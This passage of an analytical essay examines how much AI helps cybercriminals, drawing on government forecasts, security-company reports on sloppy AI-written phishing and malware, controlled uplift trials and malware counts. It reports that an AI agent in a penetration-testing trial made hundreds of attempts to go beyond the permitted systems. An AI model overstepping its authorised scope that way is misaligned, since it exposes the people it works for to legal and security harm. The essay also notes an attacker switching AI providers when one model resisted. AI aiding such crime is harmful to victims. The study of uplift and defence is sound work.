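|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
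| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The middle column is the closest match to established criminals. The NCSC expected these groups to gain very little in malware or in moving through a network, and more in deceiving people and identifying valuable data to steal. Those last two tasks take more labour, and the forum research later found gains in some of the same areas. The NCSC gave the least skilled attackers the highest ratings, though from a low base.

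The NCSC extended its forecast in May 2025 with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It again expected better use of existing techniques to make intrusions more frequent and more intense. It expected only highly capable states to exploit AI fully in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. Skilled criminals would sell AI-enabled tools as a service, which would help novices with opportunistic attacks. The NCSC also predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with the threat and a large proportion that do not, a distinction close to Murphy and Stone's.

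The agency has since published a newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, a chapter of its 2026 annual review, describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The agency's warnings have also become more urgent. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, attributed the danger to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than to new kinds of attack. An NCSC announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), attributes UK organisations' exposure to years of "tech on the cheap".

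Official forecasts support the idea that AI can raise the number of attacks without making them novel. But these forecasts are judgements based partly on classified intelligence, and their ratings cannot be converted into numbers of victims. According to Martin, as of early November 2026 experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Horne's warning strengthens the case that neglected targets are in danger, but it is much weaker evidence about mediocre tools because it concerns AI that is good at finding flaws.

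### When another stage sets the limit

A saving at one stage doesn't help a gang held back at another, and Herley himself gives an example. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so password thieves needed money mules, people who receive a transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule could handle only one or two transfers. The supply of mules limited the business, which would explain why stolen logins reportedly sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. A tool that doubled the number of stolen passwords would mostly have lowered their price.

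This objection is serious for any crime that works the same way, but ransomware does not. Its victims pay the attacker themselves, so the attacker does not have to get a transfer past the victim's bank. Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, as one of several possible strategies, and it has since become a major business. Its operators still have to launder the money, but what limits them may be other work, such as negotiating with victims or sorting through stolen files, which even a mediocre tool may speed up.

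Labour can also move from one stage to another. A criminal working alone who spends less time on emails can spend more on recruiting mules. A gang that hires specialists can't reassign them as easily, but it can use what it saves on break-ins to offer mules a larger share, which may persuade more people to take the risk. The number of additional thefts depends on how many more mules the extra money attracts. If it attracts none, the gang keeps the savings and the number of thefts stays the same.

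## The case that weak AI tools hold attackers back

All the gains described so far depend on the tool saving time without ruining too many attacks. If it ruins too many, its uplift is negative. Established attackers have more to lose than beginners, because the tool can lower a success rate of 80% much further than one of 2%.

A careful user would catch most of a tool's mistakes, so the argument applies mainly to attackers who come to rely on it. They don't check its output, so they send out attacks with visible faults that make the attacks easier for defenders to spot. They may also stop practising the skills they need to notice those faults.

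### What Proofpoint saw in 2026

The best example is TA4903, Proofpoint's name for a group that specialises in phishing and business email compromise. It used to impersonate US government bodies in sophisticated emails. According to Coker, Larson told the November conference that the group's emails had become much worse since it adopted AI. The text often doesn't match the subject line or the attachment, and some messages are blank. The group also now builds most of its phishing websites with AI coding tools. These sites are often simple and look alike in colour and layout, so targets can recognise them more easily. This evidence is unusually relevant because it compares an established group with its own earlier work.

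Larson also described errors in which some malware's comments don't match what the code does, and some phishing messages are in such flawless local language that they seem less believable, because real people make mistakes. Herley thought a crude lure can work better for a different reason, which is that it puts off people who would never pay. In August 2026 attackers used language models to write code that exploited three flaws in Chrome, a combination known as BlueMoon. The code often didn't work as intended, and it made so much noise that defenders could easily identify the attempts.

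Coker's article doesn't include the number of campaigns, an error rate, or TA4903's earnings before and after the change. Larson's account therefore shows that the emails got worse, but not that the group makes less money.

Proofpoint has also found areas where AI helps. In earlier research, reported in TahawulTech's *Cybercriminals abuse AI website creation app for phishing*, the company said that AI-written emails and scripts had had little impact, but that AI website builders were making crime easier. It had seen numerous campaigns use one such builder, Lovable, to host pages for stealing passwords and card details or for spreading malware. *A Device Code Explosion*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Larson hosts for the company, covers a fast-growing method of taking over accounts. According to the episode's summary, the method spread because of publicly available phishing kits, and AI-assisted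 tools accelerated it.

### Malware with AI features that did nothing

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of two malicious programs that use an OpenAI model while they run. The first, which the team found in three very similar versions, steals data. It uses GPT-3.5 Turbo for four purposes, none of which helps it. In two cases the model names a feature, which the program logs but never carries out. The other two calls make trivial changes. The program's log lists the AI integration as "100% operational", but Unit 42 calls it "AI theater". The calls also add noise that defenders are likely to notice.

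The program can collect data without the model, so its author would have had a slightly better tool without the AI. The AI's uplift was therefore negative, though very small. The harm may also be hypothetical. All the versions were set up to send the stolen data to a default address on the same computer, so Unit 42 thinks the author may only have been testing.

The AI in the second program did work. Before installing other malware, the program queries GPT-4 about whether it seems safe to proceed. Malware usually makes this decision with fixed rules, and Unit 42 thinks using a model could make it more accurate. The team could not tell whether AI had written either program, but it believes AI does enable less-skilled people to create working malware.

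### How many failures a time saving can absorb

The earlier example of a tool that made attempts faster but less successful can be turned into a general rule. If a tool saves a fraction *t* of the time per attempt and ruins a fraction *e* of attempts that would otherwise have worked, an attacker who spends the saved time on more attempts ends up with

**(1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *t*)**

times as many successes as before. This is less than 1 only if *e* is greater than *t*. A tool that saves 35% of the time can therefore ruin up to 35% of attempts before its user is worse off.

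As an invented example, suppose an email campaign takes 10 hours by hand, including 4 hours of writing, and always works. A tool cuts the writing to half an hour, and the attacker can either send the emails unchecked or spend time correcting them.

| What the attacker does | Hours per campaign | Campaigns in 100 hours | Share ruined | Working campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes by hand | 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
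| Uses AI unchecked | 6.5 | 15.4 | 30% | 10.8 |
| Uses AI unchecked, with more errors | 6.5 | 15.4 | 40% | 9.2 |
| Uses AI and checks it quickly | 8 | 12.5 | 5% | 11.9 |
| Uses AI and rewrites most of it | 10.5 | 9.5 | 5% | 9.0 |

In the last row, correcting the tool's output takes up all the time the tool saved. Some malicious code may need that much correction. TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* reports that AI-written malicious code did not run consistently in tests by the security company Netskope. But Netskope was testing whether models could support autonomous attacks, which is harder than saving time for a programmer who fixes the code. Some of the tests also used GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time.

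The third row shows how misplaced confidence can hurt an attacker. The attacker sees 15 campaigns go out instead of 10 and may not realise that only 9 worked. Anyone who relied on the log of the data-stealing program Unit 42 described would likewise believe that the program had features it lacked. People with a professional reputation at stake make this mistake too. The Stack reports that a speaker who had used AI presented software flaws at the hacker conference Def Con, and that members of a security mailing list later found that none of the flaws was a real security problem.

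There is much less evidence that attackers lose their skills. TA4903's decline is consistent with such a loss, but the group may instead have stopped checking its emails, taken on new members, or decided that volume matters more than quality.

### When mistakes expose the attacker

The calculation above counts only the time an attacker loses on a failed attempt. A failure can also help defenders stop the attacker's other attempts, and this is more likely when an AI tool's outputs look alike. Blackpoint Cyber's *Vibe Coded Delivery of DCRat* lists common quirks of AI-written scripts, such as filler comments and invented names. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 attributed a phishing operation's code to a language model partly because the code was full of emoji. If an attacker's websites all share such features, a defender who has found one site can use them to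 search for the rest, including those that work perfectly.

But these features are of limited use to defenders, because legitimate programmers use the same tools. Emoji in a website's code may suggest that AI wrote it, but they are not evidence of a crime. *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email*, by the security company KnowBe4, reports signs of AI at every stage of a phishing campaign, from the emails to the code of the fake page, but the emails had still got past the filters. AI can also make attacks less alike. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress examined hundreds of incidents and found no two identical lures.

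AI can also expose the people behind an attack. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency fraud whose operator left a server open to the internet. Criminals made that mistake long before AI, but this server also held the operator's prompts to coding assistants, which showed the researchers how the operator had developed the fraud.

A criminal service can survive exposure. TrustConnect, which Proofpoint investigated in early 2026, sold malware disguised as software for managing computers remotely. An episode summary for Proofpoint's podcast *DISCARDED* mentions sloppy AI-generated control panels, administrative pages open to outsiders, and a system that labelled infected machines "victims". Proofpoint disrupted the service's main infrastructure on 17 February, five weeks after its website was created. But according to Expert Insights' *Fake RMM Vendor TrustConnect Caught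 Selling Signed Malware*, the operation had moved to new infrastructure under a new name before Proofpoint published its findings. The new version had the same AI-generated look.

### Which failures defenders see

Clumsy use of AI is easier to recognise than competent use, so security companies' records can make attackers look worse at using AI than they are. Suppose 100 campaigns use AI, 30 of them clumsily and 70 competently. If defenders spot the AI in 80% of the clumsy campaigns and 10% of the competent ones, they will know of 24 clumsy campaigns and 7 competent ones. Clumsy campaigns will then make up more than three-quarters of the AI use they know about, but only 30% of the actual use.

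Some of the failures may have been tests rather than attacks. A talk at the security conference BSides Vancouver (2026) drew on material from criminals' own trial runs, which often leaks to places where defenders can collect it. Most of the AI-related samples in malware collections have also never reached a real victim. A program that fails in testing takes up some of its author's time, but it may work by the time anyone uses it against a victim.

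A flawed attack also doesn't show that the attacker would have done better without AI. The code for the BlueMoon exploit chain, for example, was noisy and unreliable, but an episode summary for Proofpoint's *DISCARDED* says that seven separate groups used it and that four espionage groups adopted it within days. If their alternative was to wait weeks for a person to write something better, even the bad version may have helped them.

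These companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which further complicates the evidence. Larson dismissed the idea that AI automatically makes people better at hacking as "marketing nonsense", but Proofpoint's own marketing makes similar claims. On Proofpoint's *AI Cyber-Attacks* page, a product marketing director says that attackers are using AI "to create smarter malware". A month before the talk, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) covered Proofpoint's warning that AI-written phishing evades familiar signals, along with the company's method of detecting it. Larson's scepticism is more credible because it contradicts this marketing, although the conclusion that defence remains the same also suits a company that already sells those defences.

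But Unit 42 has also called AI a "force multiplier" that makes attacks easier to carry out, in *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a summary of its report on hundreds of real incidents. The March study looked at AI built into malware, while the incident report covers AI that attackers use for preparation, such as writing content and researching targets. A tool could easily be useless in malware but helpful for preparation.

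Victims' impressions of how much AI helped an attacker are no more reliable, because victims rarely see how the attacker prepared. This weakens the survey reported in Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, which seems to contradict Larson directly.

### Cheap errors and the option to stop

Many attackers seem to accept poor quality in exchange for speed. Alex Holland, a threat researcher at HP, told Digital Reviews that attackers were using AI to move faster and reduce effort, not to "raise the bar". The resulting campaigns are basic, but "they still work". MSSP Alert, covering the same HP research, adds that these attackers save money by building campaigns from cheap, ready-made components. Ghosemajumder (2026), who runs Reken, goes further and calls AI's errors "features instead of bugs" for scammers.

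A blank phishing email persuades nobody, but a bulk sender loses little by sending many of them. Errors matter more to a group preparing a single intrusion against a valuable target, since one noticeable mistake may alert the target and waste weeks of work. Weak AI tools are therefore more likely to hold attackers back in careful, targeted attacks than in bulk phishing, where much of the evidence of sloppiness comes from.

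Attackers can also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. Sophos found that many users of criminal forums were sceptical about AI, and that poor attempts to build attack tools with it sometimes drew criticism and accusations of scamming. The operator in Rapid7's fraud case switched to another AI provider when one model began to resist some of the work. An established attacker can do the same, or return to the method that worked before. TA4903 has kept using AI despite its worse emails. The simplest explanation is that the group values the savings more than the quality it has lost.

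An attack group may not notice that a tool is hurting its results. Someone who sends thousands of emails learns how many people replied, but not why the others didn't, and a fall in replies could have many causes. A tool could therefore hurt results for months before its user worked out the reason. Bad tools can stay on the market even longer if there is a steady supply of beginners, because sellers can replace dissatisfied customers with new ones. Established attackers are less likely to make this mistake, since they know their results from before they had the tool.

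## What controlled trials find

TA4903's emails got worse after the group took up AI, but other things about the group may have changed at the same time. A controlled trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning similar people to do the same tasks with or without the tool. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is probably the reason.

Few controlled trials have tested AI tools in cybersecurity, and the participants have been volunteers, not criminals. The results range from no measurable gain to almost three times as many security weaknesses found. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in whom the researchers tested, what they let the control group use and what they counted.

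### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. The AI group used leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

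All participants worked on three attack chains that together covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The gains in completion were generally not statistically significant, nor were the differences in speed.

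Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Because of this floor effect, the completion rate cannot show whether the tool brought people closer to succeeding.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but did not help as much with the later questions. Established attackers already have both, so they would probably not benefit in this way.

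Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups, so about one in five AI users lost time to refusals. The trial tested the models with their safeguards in place, and the same models might have helped more without them.

The results also cover only chatbot use. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants had eight hours, whereas AI agents have since solved every one of the challenges in under an hour.

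### What a null result can rule out

A result that is not statistically significant is easily misread as evidence that the tool does nothing. How much it really rules out depends on the size of the trial. RAND's summary gives neither the number of novices nor their completion rates, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose there were 40 novices in each group, and that 40% finished without AI and 58% with it. The standard error of the 18-point difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck from one trial to the next, is

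**√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 40 + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points**

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +40 points, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But a true gain of 36 points would fit the data as well as no gain, since both are 18 points from the estimate.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The next table assumes that 40% of people finish without the tool.

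| True gain | Power with 40 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | about 1,530 |
| 18 points | 37% | about 120 |
| 30 points | 81% | about 40 |

A trial of this size would therefore miss a real 18-point gain more than half the time and would almost never detect a 5-point gain. It also could not establish that novices benefit more than technical people. With 40 people per group in both tiers, the 13-point gap between their gains would have an interval from about −18 to +44. RAND itself describes the evidence for a larger gain among novices as limited.

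Small samples are normal in this field. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 trials of AI assistance in cybersecurity and other subjects, and found a median of 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people into two equal groups would have 80% power only for gains of about 26 percentage points or more, again starting from 40%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, recommends stating what an experiment does and does not have the power to detect, a rule that would also benefit cyber trials.

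One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a trial also has to restrict people to a few ways of doing harm, so finding no gain on one does not rule out gains on others. RAND's chains tested technical intrusion, so they could not show whether AI helps someone write to more victims or negotiate a ransom.

### Timing only the people who finish

RAND's speed figures are more relevant to established attackers, whose success rates can't rise much. But the figures compare only people who finished, and AI can change who finishes.

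In a hypothetical example, ten people have eight hours to do a task. Without AI, four would need 2, 4, 6 and 7 hours, two would need 9 and 9.5 hours, and the other four would need well over 10. AI makes each person exactly a fifth faster.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish in time | 4 | 6 |
| Average time of those who finish | 4.75 hours | 5 hours |
| Hours worked by all ten | 67 | 62 |
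| Completed tasks per 100 hours | 6.0 | 9.7 |

The AI group looks slower because two slow people now finish and raise its average time. The bias reverses if AI leads slower people down dead ends until they run out of time. Only the quick ones are then averaged, and the tool appears to save more time than it does. The 2.2 and 1.4 in RAND's trial could therefore be too low or too high.

Researchers can fix this by keeping everyone in the comparison. They can count completed tasks per hour worked, including the hours of people who failed, or compare the share of each group that has finished by the end of each hour. In the example, completions per hour rise by 62%. This is more than the 25% expected from the time saving alone because the deadline had stopped two people who were close to finishing, so an attacker with no deadline would gain less.

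### Trials with experienced people

In 2024 Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model on 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Participants spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with both a search engine and the model (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports no significant gain from the model for either group.

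That is weak evidence about experts. There were only 31 of them, and everyone worked without the model first. By the second hour they might have been warmed up or tired, and the design cannot separate either effect from the model's. Another 23 people Meta had scheduled did not complete both stages.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) addressed the order problem by randomising which of two tasks each person did with AI. The 24 experts and 24 novices did reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. They had IDA Pro, the software most practitioners already use, for both tasks, so the condition without AI was close to normal work. The researchers scored each person's understanding and divided the score by the minutes spent. They kept people who solved only part of a task in the comparison, which avoids the bias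 of timing only those who finished.

With AI, novices' rate of understanding almost doubled and reached the experts' level, while the experts showed no significant change. AI helped people recognise standard algorithms much faster, but some experts lost time to its false claims about vulnerabilities. This is the best trial evidence for the view that mediocre tools do little for skilled people. However, participants used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could only read the code, not run it. The trial also had only 24 experts, too few to rule out a modest gain, and reverse engineering is a small part of most cybercrime.

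A November 2026 study found a much larger effect among penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Most participants had a sustained record of independent testing. Each had eight hours and a separate copy of the same simulated company network, with only the outer part reachable from the internet. Experts then checked the reported weaknesses and scored each one for severity.

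| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Confirmed weaknesses per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Systems with a confirmed weakness, per person | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| People who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who strayed outside the permitted systems | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both a higher score and more confirmed weaknesses. If AI made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials. The study had fewer people per group than the RAND example above, but the effect was large enough to detect without more. Counting weaknesses also provides more information than recording whether someone finished.

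The choice of outcome also mattered because all 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network. If that first break-in had been the only measure, both groups would have scored 100% and AI would have seemed useless.

The agent was unreliable. On its own, it found 22 weaknesses but never reached the internal network, so it needed people in this test. The 20 participants who used it stepped in 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, most often to tell it what to do next. Reviewers also rejected 25.5% of the weaknesses that the AI group reported, compared with about 19% for the other group. Even so, the AI group had 306 confirmed weaknesses, compared with 112 for the other group. Experienced people can evidently get a lot out of a flawed tool if they know when to overrule it.

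The agent also led its users to attack in similar ways. Of the 13 AI users who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same entry point. Two people without AI had found a route that no AI user managed to exploit. A company that fixed the entry point those 12 used might have delayed most of the AI users.

The AI group made 505 attempts to go outside the permitted systems and the other group made 8, although four people accounted for most of the 505. Such attempts are a legal problem for a professional tester, but they matter to a criminal because unplanned probing can set off alarms. The network had a filter for malicious web traffic, but the paper describes no security staff looking for intruders, so the study could not measure how much the extra probing would harm a real attacker.

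The comparison probably overstates what AI adds to experienced testers' normal work, because the control group had to work without tools that many of them would ordinarily use. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with testing experience, mostly in China, and 95% had used AI for this work in the past year. Taking AI away from such people measures how much they now depend on it, not how much one more tool would help them.

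### The Hack The Box contest

The largest comparison is the *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. It covers 1,078 teams that took part in a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges in November 2025. Teams chose whether to use AI. 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision, and 958 did not use AI.

| Teams compared | Challenges solved, AI teams relative to others | Speed advantage of AI teams |
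|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times as many | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times as many | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times as many | 312% |

The best AI teams' advantage was mainly speed, as expected from the ceiling effect. The best team overall had no AI and solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

Weaker teams also solved more with AI, but they took longer. Hack The Box said in a press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The way speed was measured may explain part of the slowdown. The figures include only teams that solved a given challenge, so AI looks slower when it helps a weak team slowly solve a challenge the team would otherwise have abandoned.

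None of these numbers isolates the effect of AI, because the teams were not comparable from the start. A team that set up an AI agent is likely to be more motivated than one that signed up casually. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

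The 3.2 also depends on Hack The Box's decision to average the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human-only team solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams solve it 20% of the time, and on a second challenge the rates are 4% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, although AI teams solve only 2.1 times as many challenges overall.

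The "top 5%" is also a doubtful measure of skill. Hack The Box ranked teams by their results in this contest, so some may have reached the top because of AI. If it took the top 5% of each group separately, the figure for AI teams is based on only six teams. The overall speed advantage is also in dispute. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that, across all teams that solved challenges, AI teams were slightly slower on average. The two accounts may use different averages, but they cannot both fairly summarize whether AI saved time.

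Newer figures from the company show a similar pattern for strong teams. In *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in August that AI-assisted teams were faster but the top human team had solved more. In *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, Woollacott (2026) reported that solve times fell and more teams completed every challenge. These figures have no control group, so the fall in solve times could come from better tools, better players or easier challenges.

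*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants at a live contest and found that teams handed more and more of the work to AI as the contest went on. Autonomous AI agents finished second overall, ahead of most human teams.

Results like that one concern whether AI can replace people, not how much it helps them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* has the same limitation, because nobody in the study worked both with and without AI. An agent outperformed nine of ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of the agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, which might matter to an attacker who hires help.

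### What a trial for established attackers would need

Researchers cannot easily recruit working criminals, so experienced penetration testers are the obvious substitute. They have similar technical skills but different incentives, and they do not risk arrest. The testers chosen should already know how to use AI. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner at using AI might gain nothing in a trial and then succeed after six months of practice.

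Both groups should keep their usual tools, including scripts, any AI they already use, and rented services where researchers can simulate them. One group should also get the AI tool being tested.

To be both practical and relevant, a trial should measure attempts per hour as its main outcome, alongside the share that succeed. If a tool raised an established attacker's success rate from 80% to 82%, a trial would need about 6,000 attempts in each group for 80% power to detect the change. If the tool let people make 25% more attempts per hour, and the standard deviation of their hourly output was 40% of the average, about 40 people per group would be enough. If everyone worked both with and without the tool, in random order, and each person's two results were closely related (a correlation of 0.7), the trial might need only about 15 people in total.

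No published trial appears to meet all of these conditions.

| Study | Participants | Control condition | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Half experts | Search engine | Attack phases completed |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Below expert level | No AI | Attack chains completed |
| Basque and colleagues | Half experts | Usual analysis software | Understanding per minute |
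| Yu and colleagues | Mostly experienced | No AI | Weaknesses found in eight hours |
| Hack The Box | Mixed, self-selected | Human-only teams | Challenges solved |

Basque and colleagues come closest in method, but they did not study attacks. Yu and colleagues studied the most relevant subject and also reported a rate of sorts, about 1.9 confirmed weaknesses per hour with AI and 0.7 without. But all the weaknesses were in one network, and a thief who has found one good way in may not need another 14. A better test would give participants many separate targets in sequence and let them decide when to give up on one and move to the next.

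Established attackers also start with methods that work, so a trial should test whether a tool improves an existing routine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a different field, between help with producing a plan from scratch and help with revising one. Its revision group worked without AI on the first day and with it on the second, but no group revised its plans without AI. People often improve a plan by looking at it again, so a trial on attackers should include a group that revises without AI.

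Keeping the two groups separate is harder than in a drug trial because anyone in the control group can open a chatbot at home. If one in five of them does so and benefits as much as the AI group, the trial will measure a true gain of 20 points as 16. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to breaking the rules. The AI tool may also change during the trial. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial said a model refused more requests after an update, which is a particular risk for trials that last for months.

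That interviewee also worried about whether the tasks resembled real attacks: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" A realistic test for established attackers would include the dull work of sorting stolen files, answering victims and arranging payment. Researchers can simulate some of this work in a laboratory, but they can't find out there whether attackers who save three hours a week would use the time to attack more victims, because that depends on how much they earn, how much they fear arrest and how much they value free time.

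## What real attacks show

Real attacks involve real incentives, but they have no control group, because nobody can watch the same gang attack the same company twice, once with AI and once without. Investigators can look for signs that an attacker used AI, but they then have to judge whether the attack would have worked anyway. Most published figures are counts of those signs and don't include that judgement.

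### Malware that mostly stayed in collections

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined whether AI-related malware reaches victims by searching records from customers' computers for 405 files with some connection to AI. Only 12 (3%) had turned up on a protected computer, and the company's products blocked every attempt to get in.

Most of the other files never threatened anyone. Researchers wrote some to demonstrate an idea, including ransomware that demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect the money. Security teams uploaded others to test their own defences. A third group was ordinary malware that used a famous name, including cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

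The 12 also include cases that counted as AI-related because of AI branding. The most widespread of the 12, a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations, posed as an AI application. Another arrived alongside AI-branded bait. Neither is evidence that AI helped anyone write malware.

Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program from a group of the same name. According to CSIS, the group openly acknowledged using AI for parts of its code. It built all seven between 1 and 6 January 2025, and Unit 42 takes that pace as a sign of AI-assisted development. The pace alone is weak evidence, because a programmer can produce a new version in minutes by changing one setting, and Unit 42 gives no figures for ransomware developers who work without AI. CSIS also reports that the group's ransomware has encryption flaws typical of templates from WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.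 Such flaws can let victims recover their files without paying.

The 3% is not the share of attacks that involve AI. Calculating that share would require the number of malicious programs of all kinds that reached the same computers, and the number of those that AI had helped to write. The records are also old, and those from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending 14 months before the report came out.

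Unit 42's search would also miss an attacker's scripts if a model wrote a new one for each victim, because it looked only for exact copies of the 405 files, which someone had already collected or published. The records come only from organisations that pay for advanced protection, which are unlikely to be the neglected firms that Murphy and Stone worry about.

### A much larger count

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched several malware collections for traces of AI in the code, such as tutorial-style comments, emoji and leftover citation marks. It found more than 50 times as many files.

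| | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 405 | 22,331 |
| Reason for inclusion | Any link to AI, including branding | Traces of AI in the file |
| Where the company looked for them | Customers' computers | Malware collections |
| Period | December 2024 to June 2025 | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Main result | 12 reached a protected computer | Signature-based antivirus missed 39% |

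Both results can be right, because Arctic Wolf counted files that people had made, while Unit 42 counted files that had reached protected computers. If 3% of Arctic Wolf's files had reached a protected computer, that would be about 670 files, and more than 21,000 would have stayed in the collections. The true figure could be quite different, because the companies chose their files differently and most of Arctic Wolf's period falls after Unit 42's records end.

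The detection results are compatible with this too. Signature-based antivirus recognises files that resemble known malware, and AI makes it easy to write malware that doesn't. More advanced products also watch what a program does once it starts, and ransomware has to encrypt files whether a person or an AI wrote it. In Arctic Wolf's own laboratory tests, its product blocked most of the samples before they could run. The 39% is therefore most worrying for organisations that have only basic antivirus.

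Even for them, the number is hard to interpret. Arctic Wolf does not say how often signatures miss new malware that people wrote without AI, so there is no baseline to compare it with. Some of the files may also have been harmless. A small subset failed at launch because they tried to load a component that doesn't exist, and antivirus companies have little reason to write signatures for programs that nobody has used in an attack.

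Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known groups or targeted attacks, and attributed the overwhelming majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors". Unknown attackers may still be skilled, since a criminal can make a steady living for years without a security company naming them. AI-written code is also harder to trace because it looks much the same regardless of who asked for it. The 1.4% is therefore better read as a minimum share for established attackers than as an estimate of their share.

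NyxStealer, a password-stealing program that its developers sell as a service, was among the more professional finds. It had gone through six generations, and people had carefully refined its AI-style code. Arctic Wolf believes mature groups are adding AI to their existing process to fix common errors and produce new versions faster. That would be throughput uplift, but a count of files cannot measure how much time attackers saved.

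### Anthropic's banned accounts

An AI company can see what attackers ask for, including requests that never lead to an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts, covering the year to March 2026. Anthropic scored each account's risk out of 100. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

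A change of that size is very unlikely to be chance, but it could have several causes. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so these were not a random sample even of the accounts Anthropic banned. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also cannot see people who use other companies' models, or open-weight models on their own computers. The increase seems to be mostly a move from low to medium risk. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, used an 11-month version of the dataset with 793 accounts and reports that fewer than 1% were rated high or critical.

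The score has three parts:

- Up to 35 points depend on the person, including how clear their intent is, how technically sophisticated they are and how they try to avoid detection.
- Up to 35 points depend on how far the model could enable the harm and how much the person's way of using it allows automation.
- Up to 30 points depend on the actual or potential consequences.

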